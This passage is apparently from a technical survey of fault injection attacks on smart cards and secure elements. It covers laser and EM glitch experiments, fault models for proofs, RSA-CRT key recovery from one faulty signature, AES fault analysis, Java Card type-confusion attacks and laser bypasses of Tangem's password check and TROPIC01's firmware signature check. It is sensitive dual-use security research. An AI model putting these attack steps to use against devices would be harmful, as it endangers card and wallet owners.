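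Moro, Dehbaoui and colleagues (2013), in *Electromagnetic fault injection*, carried out one of the most detailed studies of how electromagnetic pulses change execution on a 32-bit microcontroller. The chip had some protection against clock and voltage glitches but no shield against electromagnetic pulses. After each pulse, they stopped the program and read the processor's registers through a debugging connection. They then simulated the program, replacing the targeted instruction with each other possible instruction in turn. If no replacement produced the register values they had observed, they concluded that the pulse had changed data and not the instruction.

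In one experiment they ran a single instruction 10,000 times with the same pulse. The instruction loaded a fixed number from permanent memory into a register:

| Loaded value | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 60.1% |
| One particular wrong value | 27.4% |
| A second wrong value | 12.3% |
| Two further wrong values | 0.1% each |

About 40% of the runs went wrong, producing four wrong values, two of which accounted for almost all of the wrong results. In all four, some bits had changed from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. An attacker who knows this pattern can prepare for the likely outcomes. For example, if a fault turned the stored PIN into one of two predictable numbers, the attacker could enter one of them.

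Moro and colleagues could not produce similar faults when the program loaded a value from working memory. When they moved the coil across a square 3 mm wide, only a few positions produced a wrong value. Others crashed the chip, triggered its built-in error handling or had no effect.

One experiment disturbed a program that added eight numbers. In every run that ended with a wrong sum, exactly one of the eight was missing from the total. This looks like a skipped addition, but Moro and colleagues noted that many faults could explain it. The term "instruction skip" therefore often describes the result of a fault, and the chip may have done something else internally.

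Dutertre examined instruction skips more directly with a laser. The program loaded ten numbers into ten registers of an 8-bit microcontroller, and a missing number showed which instruction had failed. The results were consistent with the laser turning the instruction into a "no operation", which does nothing. The timing of the pulse determined which instruction failed, and a longer pulse removed several in a row. Dutertre could also remove two instructions and leave the one between them intact, so a fault model that allows only one skip per run can underestimate what a laser can do.

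Dutertre also tested circuits made with a much newer, 28-nanometre manufacturing process. Of 216 faults in a block of flip-flops, 149 changed one bit, 62 changed two, four changed three and one changed twenty. In an encryption circuit made with the same process, he collected 26,380 faulty results. Three quarters were consistent with the laser disturbing a single byte, and in 98% of those it had changed just one bit. Single-bit faults were still common on modern chips, although the shrinking of transistors suggested they would not be. However, a defence that handles only single-bit faults would have missed many of the others.

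Summary success rates are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on whether the experimenters have already found the right moment to inject the fault. Liu and colleagues give rough figures of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers, each from a single experiment. *From if to Oops* (2026) used clock glitches to skip a comparison on a microcontroller. In a test covering many possible moments, three of 1,281 attempts succeeded. In another test, nearly every attempt worked after the researchers found the single clock cycle that mattered.

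The search method also affects whether an attacker finds a working fault. *GlitchLab* (2026) describes software that adjusts a voltage glitch according to the chip's previous reactions. It found a working fault in every trial on three microcontrollers of the same model, including one that bypassed a password check, where fixed reference settings had failed. The paper recommends reporting separately how much effort it takes to find a fault, how reliably the fault recurs and how much of the range of possible faults the search covered. For a certified card, the effort of finding the fault is usually the more informative number, because an attacker can practise on cards bought for the purpose. None of these experiments used a certified secure element, whose sensors and redundant checks should make faults harder to find and repeat.

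### The fault as a second transition relation

A fault model can take the same form as the relation → in the proof. Let ⇢ be the set of faulty steps that an attacker can cause. For the PIN check, with tries left t, entered PIN e, stored PIN p and unlocked state u as before, skipping line n means

(n, t, e, p, u) ⇢ (n + 1, t, e, p, u),

where "end" follows line 5. The program moves on to the next line and nothing else changes.

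The faulty-step relation ⇢ contains three of the model's parameters. The effect determines how the two states differ, the place determines which lines have a faulty step, and the time can limit when in the run that step is available. The number of faults has a separate bound, k. An execution under attack is a sequence of states in which every step belongs to → or ⇢, with at most k steps in ⇢. When k = 0, these executions are exactly the traces of the original theorem.

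The premise about C, the steps that the physical card can take, therefore changes from C ⊆ → to C ⊆ → ∪ ⇢, with the added assumption that an attacker cannot cause more than k faulty steps in one run. The new premise is easier to believe, but the theorem has to cover more executions and may turn out to be false.

How much to include in ⇢ is a matter of judgement. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) describes a narrow model that adds an extra path wherever the processor might skip a branch but leaves out arbitrary changes to data, on the assumption that attackers have little use for errors they cannot predict or control. This keeps the analysis manageable, but the assumption does not always hold, since some of the data errors in the experiment by Moro and colleagues were quite predictable. At the other extreme, a model that allows any change to any value makes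 every security property false, since one faulty step could set u to true directly. A useful model has to lie between the two, and only measurements on the actual chip can show whether it leaves out something important.

### The PIN check with one skipped instruction

Suppose the stored PIN is 4072 and a thief enters 1111 with three tries left. The thief causes one fault, which skips line 3:

| Line about to run | Tries left | Card unlocked | How the program got there |
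|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no | Start |
| 2 | 3 | no | Correct step |
| 3 | 2 | no | Correct step |
| 4 | 2 | no | **Faulty step** |
| 5 | 3 | no | Correct step |
| end | 3 | yes | Correct step |

The processor executes lines 4 and 5 as written. Line 4 restores the counter, so the number of tries left does not show that anyone entered a wrong PIN.

The proof's invariant, that e equals p from line 4 onwards, held because the program could reach line 4 only from line 3 when e = p. The fault adds a step from line 3 to line 4 that doesn't depend on e or p, so the invariant no longer holds at line 4.

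Skipping other lines has different consequences:

| Skipped line | Result for someone who enters a wrong PIN |
|---|---|
| 1 | The card makes a comparison although no tries are left |
| 2 | The card does not deduct a try for this guess |
| 3 | The card unlocks |
| 4 or 5 | None, because the program has already stopped at line 3 |

Whether a program withstands a fault model depends on which of its properties is being checked. If a fault skips line 1, the theorem still holds because the card unlocks only for the right PIN, but the card no longer stops comparing PINs after three wrong entries. If the counter is an unsigned byte, subtracting one from 0 gives 255, and line 1 then allows the thief another 255 guesses without any further fault.

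The counter also gives some protection against faults. If a glitch at line 3 works with probability q and each failed attempt uses up a try, a thief with three tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)³. At the rate of three in 1,281, this is 0.7%, still more than 20 times the chance of guessing the PIN. At q = 50%, it is 87.5%. These rates are only illustrations for a card, but attackers practise first because raising q improves their odds so much. They can practise on a card whose PIN they know, since entering the PIN restores the counter at any time.

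#### Below the level of program lines

Line 3 is not one instruction on a real processor. A compiler might translate it into four:

```
a  load the entered PIN
b  load the stored PIN
c  compare them and set a flag if they are equal
d  if the flag is not set, jump to "stop"
```

Skipping d has the effect shown above. Skipping c leaves the flag as an earlier instruction set it. On many processors, a subtraction sets the same flag when its result is zero. If the subtraction in line 2 was the last instruction to affect the flag, skipping c unlocks the card only on the thief's last allowed try.

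The compiler could also arrange the code the other way round, so that the processor jumps to line 4 if the PINs are equal and otherwise continues to the instructions that stop the program. Skipping the jump would then not help the thief, who would have to skip one of the stopping instructions instead. Because the source code is the same in both cases, a fault model for C code can include errors that cannot occur in the compiled program and miss others that can.

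Some faults suppress only part of what an instruction does. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a thesis about a processor design that checks in hardware whether each memory access stays within its permitted bounds, considers a fault that suppresses only this check while the access still takes place. An analysis that only deletes instructions would miss this case, because deleting the instruction would also delete the forbidden access. Moving a security check from software to hardware therefore hides it from the programmer but does not necessarily protect it from faults.

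### Neighbouring attacks and errors

Side-channel attacks only observe the chip. Attackers measure a computation's duration, power draw or electromagnetic emissions and infer the secret from them. The chip executes every instruction correctly, so the premise C ⊆ → remains true, but the secret leaks through quantities that the model does not contain. Attackers often combine side-channel measurements with fault injection. According to ENISA, power measurements can reveal when a sensitive operation takes place and thus when to apply a glitch.

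Circuit editing changes the chip permanently. An attacker can use a focused ion beam to cut or add connections in the silicon, for instance to disconnect a sensor before attempting a glitch. The edited chip follows a different transition relation in every run, whereas after an ordinary injected fault a chip returns to the correct one. ENISA classes the more capable ion beam machines as bespoke. The distinction from fault injection is not strict, because a laser pulse that is too strong can also permanently damage a memory cell.

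Radiation causes errors by nearly the same physics as a laser, but at random times and places. Liu and colleagues mention a 1975 study that found four such errors in 17 years of satellite operation. They also mention an election in which a voting system counted 4,096 extra votes (2¹², the value of a single bit), which they attribute to a cosmic ray. Engineers can protect a system against random errors by making harmful ones sufficiently rare on average. That is not enough against an attacker, who aims at the most harmful bit and tries again after each failure.

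Software alone can also trigger hardware faults. Many processors let system software adjust their voltage and clock speed to save energy, and Yuce and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious driver used these settings to disturb a program running on another part of the same processor. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. Both attacks require a program running on the device, but the attacker may be far away. On a card such as MultiApp V5.1, applets loaded after release are not allowed to contain native code, so a malicious applet would normally have to break out of the virtual machine before it could change voltage settings.

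## From one wrong instruction to a broken security property

Skipping line 3 of the PIN check unlocks the card immediately because that line is the test that protects it. Most of the code on a real card is less obviously critical, but an attacker can still exploit a fault in it. If a fault corrupts one of the many multiplications in a digital signature, the attacker may be able to work out the card's key from the wrong result. A fault in one instruction of an application that has no access to secrets can let that application read another's data.

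### Recovering an RSA key from a faulty signature

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997), in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults*, showed that a single wrong signature can reveal the key that produced it. Their best-known example concerns RSA, a common method for digital signatures. An RSA key consists of two public numbers, N and e, and a secret number d. N is the product of two large primes, p and q. To sign a message, which software first converts into a number x smaller than N, the card computes

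S = x^d mod N,

the remainder when x^d is divided by N. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that S^e mod N equals x. Someone who knows p and q can easily compute d, so the key is safe only as long as nobody can factor N.

Computing S directly is slow because the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Most implementations therefore compute x^d mod p and x^d mod q separately and combine the two halves. This works because, by the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number below N has both remainders. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton explain in the journal version of their work, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), that each half needs half as many multiplications, and that each multiplication takes a quarter of the time because the numbers are half as long. Each half therefore takes an eighth as long as the direct computation, and the whole signature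 takes a quarter as long.

Suppose a fault changes the half computed modulo q and leaves the other half intact. The card combines them into a wrong signature Ŝ, which has the same remainder as S modulo p but a different one modulo q. The difference S − Ŝ is therefore divisible by p and not by q. Since p and q are the only prime factors of N,

gcd(S − Ŝ, N) = p,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. A computer can find it almost instantly, even for numbers too large to factor.

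Small numbers show each step. Let p = 11, q = 13, N = 143, e = 7 and d = 103, and let the message be 5. To combine the halves, the card multiplies the first by 78 and the second by 66, adds the products and takes the remainder modulo 143. (78 leaves remainder 1 modulo 11 and 0 modulo 13, and 66 does the reverse.)

| Step | Correct run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Half modulo 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Half modulo 13 | 8 | **9** |
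| Combined signature | 125 | 48 |
| Signature^7 mod 143 | 5 | 126 |

The two signatures differ by 77, and gcd(77, 143) = 11. Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other prime, 13. The attacker can then find d, the number for which 7 × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 10 × 12 = 120. Here d is 103, since 7 × 103 = 721 = 6 × 120 + 1.

The attacker can find p without the correct signature, using only the faulty signature, the message and the public key. Boneh and colleagues credit this improvement to Arjen Lenstra. Because Ŝ is correct modulo p, Ŝ^e and x have the same remainder modulo p but not modulo q, so gcd(Ŝ^e − x, N) = p. In the example, 48^7 mod 143 is 126, and gcd(126 − 5, 143) = gcd(121, 143) = 11. The attacker must know the complete number that the card signed, including any padding the software added to the message.

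The attack needs very little control over the fault. The kind and number of errors do not matter, as long as they affect only one half. In the example, any of the twelve wrong values modulo 13 would reveal the factor 11. The fault is also easy to time, because the two halves take up nearly all the signing time.

The attack works only if the fault corrupts one half of the calculation and the card carries out the rest correctly. Suppose the fault instead changes the message from 5 to 6 before the card starts to compute. Both halves then change, and the card outputs 7, which is a valid signature for 6. The difference 125 − 7 = 118 has no factor in common with 143, so the attacker learns nothing about the key.

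In both versions of the paper, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton called their attacks theoretical and knew of no published experiment. In 2001 they still thought the sensors in most smart cards would probably make useful faults cost more than they were worth. ENISA now includes recovering RSA keys from faulty results among the attacks that smart card evaluators must consider.

### Faults in other cryptographic computations

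A card that computes RSA signatures without splitting them gives away less with each fault. It works through the bits of d one at a time, and a flipped bit in an intermediate result produces a wrong signature that depends on only some of those bits. The attacker guesses a few bits of d, uses the public key to test the guess and repeats this with more faulty signatures. Boneh and colleagues give rough numbers of faults for several methods, assuming a 1,024-bit N where RSA is involved:

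| Computation | Faulty results needed |
|---|---|
| RSA signature in two halves | 1 |
| Fiat–Shamir identification | 10 |
| RSA signature without the split | 1,000 |
| Schnorr identification | 10,000 |

The Fiat–Shamir and Schnorr protocols let a card prove that it knows a secret without revealing it. In Fiat–Shamir, the card chooses a random number r, sends r² mod N to the reader and waits for a challenge. The challenge selects some of the card's secret numbers, and the card replies with their product multiplied by r. If a fault flips one bit of r during the wait, r becomes r + E, where E is plus or minus a power of two. The reader can compute (r + E)² from the reply and the card's public key. Subtracting r² leaves 2Er + E², so the reader can solve for r for each possible E. It can then divide the reply by r + E to get the product of the secrets. An attacker who controls the reader also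 decides how long the card waits, which makes the fault easy to time.

Differential fault analysis applies the idea to ciphers by comparing correct and faulty encryptions of the same data. According to Boneh and colleagues, Biham and Shamir first used faults in this way against DES, an older cipher. Its successor, AES, transforms the data in ten rounds when used with a 128-bit key. Suppose a fault changes one byte just before the last mixing step, in round nine. This step spreads the error over four bytes, but only in 4 × 255 = 1,020 possible patterns. The attacker tries every value of the four bytes of the final round key that affect this part of the ciphertext, about 4.3 billion combinations. For each combination, the attacker works backwards from the correct and faulty ciphertexts and keeps it only if the difference matches one of the patterns. About a thousand combinations survive, and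 a second faulty ciphertext usually eliminates all but the right one. If the fault occurs one round earlier, the attacker can find all sixteen bytes of the final round key in this way, so two faulty ciphertexts and the correct one are normally enough to recover the whole AES key.

This attack needs a more specific fault than the RSA attack does, and ENISA warns that inaccurate timing or an unexpected error can make the key much harder to recover. But single-byte errors were common in Dutertre's laser experiment on an encryption circuit.

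### How a well-typed application becomes an ill-typed one

The second route from a fault to a breach uses one application on a Java Card to reach another application's data, without attacking the cryptography. Java Card bytecode handles both numbers and references, which identify objects in the card's memory. In a well-typed application, no instruction uses a number as a reference. Without this rule, an application could try numbers until it reached another application's key. Bytecode verification enforces the rule, and the firewall checks object ownership at run time.

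*Towards the Hardware Accelerated Defensive Virtual Machine* (2012) points out that a fault can make the card misread stored bytecode after verification has accepted it. In a combined attack, the attacker writes an application that passes verification and then uses a fault to make the card execute it as a different, ill-typed program.

Vetillard and Ferrari (2010), in *Combined Attacks and Countermeasures*, give a short example. They assumed that a fault could make the card read a zero in place of a byte from permanent memory. In Java Card bytecode, zero is the code for an instruction that does nothing. Their application contains a harmless-looking function that compares an index with 119 before using it to look up a reference in the application's own list. But 119 is also the code for an instruction that returns a reference:

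| Part of the stored program | Meaning during verification | Meaning after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| First byte | Take the index | Take the index |
| Second byte | Take the next byte as a number | Do nothing |
| Third byte, 119 | The number to compare with the index | Return the value just taken as a reference |
| Remaining bytes | Compare, then look up a reference | Not executed |

The function now returns the index itself as a reference, and the attacker may be able to choose the index in a command to the card. The verifier correctly accepted the stored program, because that program's instructions never turn a number into a reference.

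The firewall should still reject a forged reference to another application's key. But its decision depends on a conditional jump, as line 3 of the PIN check does, and a second fault can force that jump to take the branch that allows access.

### Experiments with combined attacks

Vetillard and Ferrari worked for Trusted Labs, a company that evaluates smart cards, and a hardware laboratory injected the faults for them. On a common Java Card platform with what they called a medium level of security, the laboratory bypassed the firewall undetected in about 10% of attempts. A complete attack similar to the example revealed another application's key in about 5% of attempts. The attacker can spread the steps over several commands, so the faults don't all have to succeed within one.

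Vetillard and Ferrari write that the platform had "received many security certifications", although experts knew it was sensitive to software attacks. They do not name the certification schemes. They describe the platform as typical of smaller vendors, whose cards can obtain certificates, "at least private ones", by relying on encryption to protect sensitive data. The experiment therefore shows that a certified card was vulnerable, but it does not show that a card certified at AVA_VAN.5 was.

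It also left out some of the work of a real attack. Vetillard and Ferrari planted the vulnerable code themselves and made little effort to hide it. An application that sends a key out of the card unencrypted would look suspicious even in a basic code review. The attacker also has to know which reference identifies the key, for instance from a memory dump of a development card. Most cards require cryptographic authentication before anyone can load an application, but an attacker could try to avoid this step by looking for a usable byte pattern in an application already on the card.

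Barbu, Thiebeauld and Guerin (2010), in *Attacks on Java Card 3.0 Combining Fault and Logical Attacks*, tested the defence of verifying bytecode on the card itself. The Connected Edition of Java Card 3 makes this mandatory, so an attacker cannot avoid the verifier. The researchers still got ill-formed code to run by changing a legal application's behaviour after the card had accepted it. In a second attack, they could replace any installed method with malicious bytecode. On-card verification therefore stops an attacker from changing code between verification and loading, but not between loading and execution.

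The following year, researchers attacked other parts of the virtual machine. In *Java Card Operand Stack*, Barbu, Duc and Hoogvorst (2011) showed experimentally that faults in the operand stack, where bytecode instructions keep their working values, also make such attacks possible. In *Combined Software and Hardware Attacks on the Java Card Control Flow*, Bouffard, Iguchi-Cartigny and Lanet (2011) first changed a function's return address using software alone, on a card without a verifier. For their second attack, they assumed a card with a partial verifier and used a laser to divert the program.

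All of these attacks need a fault at the right place. *Java Card combined attacks with localization-agnostic fault injection* (Lancia, 2012) describes an application that makes the place matter much less. The application creates one object containing numbers, then fills most of the card's permanent memory with objects whose fields all refer to it. If a fault changes any of these references, the new reference probably leads to one of the many other objects, and the card then treats the references in that object as numbers. The application can find the altered field, use it to write any number into that object, and then use the number as a reference.

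Lancia calculated the best arrangement for a card with 80 kilobytes of permanent memory. With 519 objects of 61 references each, and two bytes per reference, the references fill 63,318 bytes. A fault at a random position in this memory would have a 79% chance of hitting one of them. Lancia simulated faults at random positions and then in each byte in turn, and most of them produced the confusion. The simulation changed one byte at a time in Oracle's reference implementation of Java Card. It did not measure how often a laser could change a byte on a real card without setting off an alarm.

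Lancia's attack may not need a second fault to get past the firewall. The firewall usually reads an object's owner from the header stored with the object. A forged reference can make it read unrelated bytes as a header. If those bytes happen to match the owner value for the attacker's application, the check passes even though the firewall is working correctly. Lancia reports that ill-typed code gained illegal access to memory in this way on modern virtual machines.

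| Work | Target | Fault | Result | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbu and colleagues | "A recent device" with Java Card 3 | Disturbance of a legal application at run time | Ill-formed code ran despite verification on the card | Not given in the abstract |
| Vetillard and Ferrari | A medium-security Java Card | A byte read as zero and a forced firewall decision | Another application's key disclosed in about 5% of attempts | Many certificates, schemes not named |
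| Bouffard and colleagues | A card assumed to have a partial verifier | Laser disturbance of the program's path | Execution diverted | Not given in the abstract |
| Lancia | Simulated reference implementation | One changed byte in permanent memory | 79% calculated chance of hitting a usable reference | No physical card |

### What happens to the proof

The proof for a verified virtual machine would still hold after a successful combined attack on the card. As with the skipped line in the PIN check, at least one step of the attack belongs to the faulty-step relation ⇢ and not to →, and the theorem is only about →.

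Other attacks exploit software mistakes instead of injecting faults. ENISA describes well-formed applications that cause type confusion by abusing a card's transaction mechanism, which is supposed to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. Every instruction runs as specified, but the virtual machine's code is wrong. An attempt to prove that this code enforces the isolation rule would have failed.

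| Attack | What fails | Consequence for an isolation proof |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an ill-typed application without verification | The assumption that all bytecode is valid | The theorem does not apply |
| Exploiting a mistake with a well-typed application | The code of the virtual machine | A proof covering this code could not succeed |
| Combining a well-typed application with a fault | The premise that the card takes only permitted steps | The theorem holds for the model but does not cover this run of the card |

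The fault lasts only a moment, but the theorem still does not apply when normal execution resumes. The proof relies on invariants such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". A forged reference makes this invariant false, so the proof guarantees nothing about the steps that follow. In Lancia's simulation, one byte changes and the virtual machine executes every later instruction correctly, including those that read forbidden memory.

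The RSA example has the same structure. A proof could show that the signing program returns x^d mod N for every message x. The faulty output 48 does not contradict this theorem, because the program as written never produces 48 for the message 5. But the key was secure only if the card never released a wrong signature like this one.

None of these experiments attacked the verified Thales virtual machine. They took place at least ten years before its version 5.0 received an EAL7 certificate, so their success rates are weak evidence about that product. The reasoning still applies to it, because proving the firewall's code correct does not stop a fault from forcing the firewall to allow an access. The verified card may well be much harder to attack, but that would be because of its sensors and other defences against faults.

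### Whether checking the result solves the problem

Boneh and colleagues considered it simplest to have the device check every value before releasing it. For an RSA signature, this is straightforward:

```
1  compute S in two halves
2  if S^e mod N != x: stop
3  output S
```

In the example, the card would compute 48^7 mod 143 = 126, see that this is not 5 and output nothing. The check works against any fault that changes only one half of the signature. However, line 2 is itself an instruction, or several, that the chip has to execute correctly. Consider an attacker who can corrupt one half in line 1, skip line 2, or do both:

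| Fault in line 1 | Line 2 skipped | Output | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 125 | Nothing about the key |
| Yes | No | None | Nothing about the key |
| No | Yes | 125 | Nothing about the key |
| Yes | Yes | 48 | The factor 11 |

The check therefore protects the key if the attacker can cause only one of these faults per run, but not if the attacker can cause two. This improvement may be smaller than it seems. Suppose the first fault succeeds half the time and the second succeeds one time in ten, roughly the rate at which the laboratory got past the firewall for Vetillard and Ferrari. If the two faults are independent, one run in twenty produces a faulty signature, and the attacker needs only one such signature. Unlike the PIN check, a signing function may not limit the number of attempts.

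A single fault can defeat the check if the fault model includes jumps. Suppose the program stores the first part of the sum, 78 × 4 mod 143 = 26, in the variable S before adding the second part. If a fault makes it jump from there to line 3, the card outputs 26. This number is correct modulo 11 and wrong modulo 13, so gcd(125 − 26, 143) = 11. The same three lines can be safe under one fault model and unsafe under another, so anyone proving an RSA countermeasure secure has to state which faults the proof covers.

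The card could also compute the signature twice and compare the results, but this fails if the same error occurs both times. That can happen, since two wrong values dominated the experiment by Moro and colleagues. If an attacker could cause these two errors independently in each computation, at the same rates as in the experiment (27.4% and 12.3%), both computations would give the same wrong result in about 9% of cases (0.274² + 0.123²), and the attacker would not have to disturb the comparison.

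ENISA describes a fault attack on the check a card makes before it loads a new application. The sender must first prove knowledge of secret keys and open a secure channel. A simple implementation tests whether the channel is open and rejects the loading command if it is not. An attacker who makes the card skip this test can load an application without knowing the keys or breaking any encryption. The fault must succeed on at least two successive loading commands, and the attacker usually has to start again after a failure. With a 10% chance of success per command, two successes in a row would occur in 1% of attempts.

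Adding checks to protect earlier checks may increase the number of faults an attacker needs, but the last check always depends on the chip executing it correctly. Checks also take time. Vetillard and Ferrari considered redundancy practical in the firewall, which runs only when an application uses an object, but much harder to accommodate in the interpreter's main loop, which runs for every bytecode instruction. In their example, the fault that turned a number into a reference occurred in that loop.

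## Published fault attacks on secure elements

The Java Card experiments did not show whether a fault can defeat a chip with a known high-level certificate, because Vetillard and Ferrari did not name their card's certificates and Lancia used a simulation. Attacks on hardware wallets provide clearer evidence. A hardware wallet is a device that stores the secret keys to its owner's cryptocurrency and uses them to sign payments. Anyone who can make it sign can take the money, so its secure element must resist attacks by a thief who has the device.

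Most of the attacks below come from Ledger Donjon, the security research team of the French company Ledger. Ledger sells hardware wallets that compete with the ones containing these chips, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the chips are weak. The team's reports describe failed attempts and unconfirmed guesses as well as successes, which makes them more credible, but the times and success rates are the team's own figures.

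### The Tangem card

Tangem sells a plastic card wallet. A Samsung S3D232A secure element in the card generates and stores the master key and signs payments that the owner prepares in a phone app. The key never leaves the chip, and anyone who steals the card still needs the owner's password. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes how the team used a single laser pulse to replace this password with its own. The team reported the attack to Tangem on 10 February 2026.

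#### The check that failed

Tangem's cards come in sets of two or three that share a master key. By default, an owner who forgets the password can reset it by presenting two cards from the same set. One card then enters a recovery state, in which it accepts a new password without the old one. Tangem's own firmware, which runs directly on the Samsung chip, implements these rules.

Ledger Donjon could not read the firmware, but the phone app's source code is public and reveals which commands the card accepts. The team inferred that the command for changing the password had to contain logic of roughly this form:

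```
1  if in_recovery: go to line 3
2  if old_password != stored_password: stop
3  stored_password = new_password
```

The intended policy is that nobody can replace the password without either the old password or a second card. Proving this for these three lines would be as easy as for the PIN check, since the program reaches line 3 only if the card is in recovery or the old password is right. But a single fault that makes the program jump from line 1 to line 3 breaks the policy. The attacker doesn't need a second card, because the fault replaces the procedure that normally puts the card into recovery.

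Owners can switch the recovery feature off, but the attack also worked on a card with recovery switched off. The setting seems to block only the command that starts recovery, while the test in line 1 still runs. Ledger Donjon recommends testing the setting inside the password command as well, and checking the recovery state at several points. Like the second comparison in the PIN check, the test of the setting would be redundant without faults, but an attacker would have to defeat it too.

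The password command also has no limit on failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds at the rate used earlier for the PIN check, three in 1,281, a thief who can try 1,000 times has a 90% chance of success.

#### How the chip's defences reacted

When the laser hit the chip, the chip's power consumption often showed a short burst typical of a write to permanent memory. After about 256 of these bursts, the cards stopped working permanently, which limited the number of attempts even though the password command did not. Ledger Donjon suspects that the chip counts the disturbances it detects and disables itself when the count reaches a limit, but could not confirm this without the firmware.

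The team cut the power as soon as such a write began, so the new count never reached the memory. The team could not recognise every write, but a card now lasted more than a day of testing, compared with a few minutes before. The PIN check prevents this by deducting a try before the comparison, but a chip cannot use the same defence against a laser pulse because it can only record the pulse after it arrives.

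The team worked out when the check took place by comparing the chip's electromagnetic emissions during a permitted and a forbidden password change. Pulses aimed at the memories either had no visible effect or set off the chip's fault detection, probably because error-correcting codes protect the stored data. The general logic circuits were less well protected. In one region, pulses produced error messages that the password command does not normally give, which suggested that the program had skipped an instruction or taken a wrong branch. After the team narrowed its search to this region, the card accepted a new password within about an hour.

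The same fault then worked on a second and third card. This matters more than the first success because it shows that the chip is vulnerable in the same place from card to card. Ledger Donjon has not published the exact location of that place, which protects owners but makes the result harder for others to check.

#### What the certificate covered

ANSSI (2024) certified the S3D232A and six related Samsung chips at EAL6+ after CEA-Leti evaluated them. The plus sign marks one addition to the EAL6 requirements, a fuller summary of the security functions in the security target, and does not indicate extra resistance to attack.

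In its certification report, ANSSI explains that the chip alone is not a usable product and that the evaluation excludes the application software that will run on it. The laboratory therefore considered very generic attacks, and only an evaluation of the complete product can establish its security. Tangem's password check was thus outside the scope of the certificate. Ledger Donjon cites the chip's certificate as the source of the card's EAL6+ rating and mentions no separate evaluation of Tangem's firmware.

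This does not entirely clear the chip. The chip's requirements, according to the sec-certs entry for its certificate, include resistance to physical attack, limited fault tolerance and the preservation of a secure state after a failure. If a laser pulse changes the course of a program without stopping it, these functions appear to have failed. But chip makers do not promise that every instruction will survive every pulse, and ANSSI makes users of the certified chip responsible for following Samsung's guidance, which includes a note on secure programming. That guidance is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tangem ignored a recommendation or the chip was weaker than Samsung had led its customers to expect.

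A composite evaluation of the whole card at AVA_VAN.5 would probably have found the weakness, which Ledger Donjon found without the source code or the chip laboratory's report on known attack paths. The evaluators would have had both, and a single test guarding a password reset is easy to spot in source code.

A certificate for a later version of the chip gives a good indication of what Samsung modelled formally. In this document, ANSSI (2025) assigns EAL5 with ten additions to the chip as a whole and EAL6 to only four parts of it:

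- control of access to memory;
- control of access to the bootloader, the program that loads software onto the chip;
- the reaction of the security detectors to incidents;
- the rule that the chip cannot return to test mode.

The ten additions bring the whole chip up to all the requirements of EAL6 except the formal security policy model. The four parts are therefore very probably the ones that have such a model, and they resemble the functions of the Thales AQUARIUS chip that suit formal proof. The model for the earlier version probably covered much the same parts. None of these parts could be a password check, since Samsung did not write Tangem's firmware.

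In 2017, ANSSI certified an earlier version of the chip at EAL5 with two additions, including AVA_VAN.5. The later rise to EAL6+ therefore did not change the category of attacker the chip had to withstand.

#### The cost, and Tangem's position

Ledger Donjon puts the cost of its laboratory at about $250,000. The attack also required specialists in hardware and software security and a long initial study of the chip. After that, each card took about two hours, including preparation, and every attempt to repeat the attack succeeded. The 100% success rate is a rough guide because successes are described on only three cards, but it is plausible that repeating the attack takes little effort, since the same location worked each time. Evaluators would express the money, expertise and time required as an attack potential score.

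The attack leaves visible damage, so an attacker could not borrow a card, reset its password and return it unnoticed. Ledger Donjon accepts that owners are not at risk unless their card is lost or stolen. Tangem cannot fix the vulnerable check in cards already in circulation because the cards cannot receive new firmware.

In *Laser Fault Injection (LFI) Attacks Against Secure Elements*, an article on Tangem's website, Dike-Ndulue argues that such attacks matter little in practice and lists six barriers: physical access, opening the chip, expensive equipment, a long search for the right settings, rare expertise and the risk of destroying the chip without success. The article discusses attacks on other companies' chips and does not mention the one on Tangem's own card, so it is not a reply to Ledger Donjon.

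Dike-Ndulue is right that phishing is the greater danger for most wallet owners, because a criminal can reach thousands of them by email without stealing anything physical. But Dike-Ndulue also claims that every chip needs its own search for settings and that attackers cannot spread the cost of their equipment over many targets. The Tangem attack contradicts both claims. The team searched for settings once and then needed two hours per card, or four cards in a working day. Over 100 stolen cards, the equipment would cost $2,500 per card. The remaining obstacle is obtaining cards worth the effort.

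### TROPIC01

A firmware update could have fixed Tangem's check, but an update mechanism gives attackers another target. TROPIC01, a secure element from Tropic Square, has such a mechanism. Tropic Square has published the hardware design and most of the firmware, except for the laser detectors and the main processor's built-in start-up code. The Trezor Safe 7 wallet uses the chip to verify PINs.

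Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how the team made the chip run firmware its maker had not signed. The account mentions neither a Common Criteria certificate nor a formal model for TROPIC01, so the attack is evidence about this design, not about certified chips.

#### Bypassing the signature check

The chip accepts new firmware only with a valid digital signature. The signature method, Ed25519, works with points on a curve. Anyone can add these points and multiply them by whole numbers, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The signer keeps a secret number a and publishes the point A = a·B, where B is a fixed point known to everyone. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh secret number r and computes

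R = r·B and S = r + E·a,

where E is a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of R, A and the message. (In practice S is a remainder modulo a fixed number, which does not affect the argument.) The signature consists of R and S. The chip computes Q = S·B − E·A and accepts the signature if Q equals R. For a genuine signature this is always true, because

Q = (r + E·a)·B − E·a·B = r·B = R.

Someone who doesn't know a cannot feasibly find an R and S that pass the test for a new message. The laser attack avoids this difficulty by targeting the few instructions that act on the result. In simplified form, the published code is:

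```
1  if Q == R: go to line 4
2  result = 1, meaning "invalid"
3  go to line 5
4  result = a long fixed number, meaning "valid"
5  finish
```

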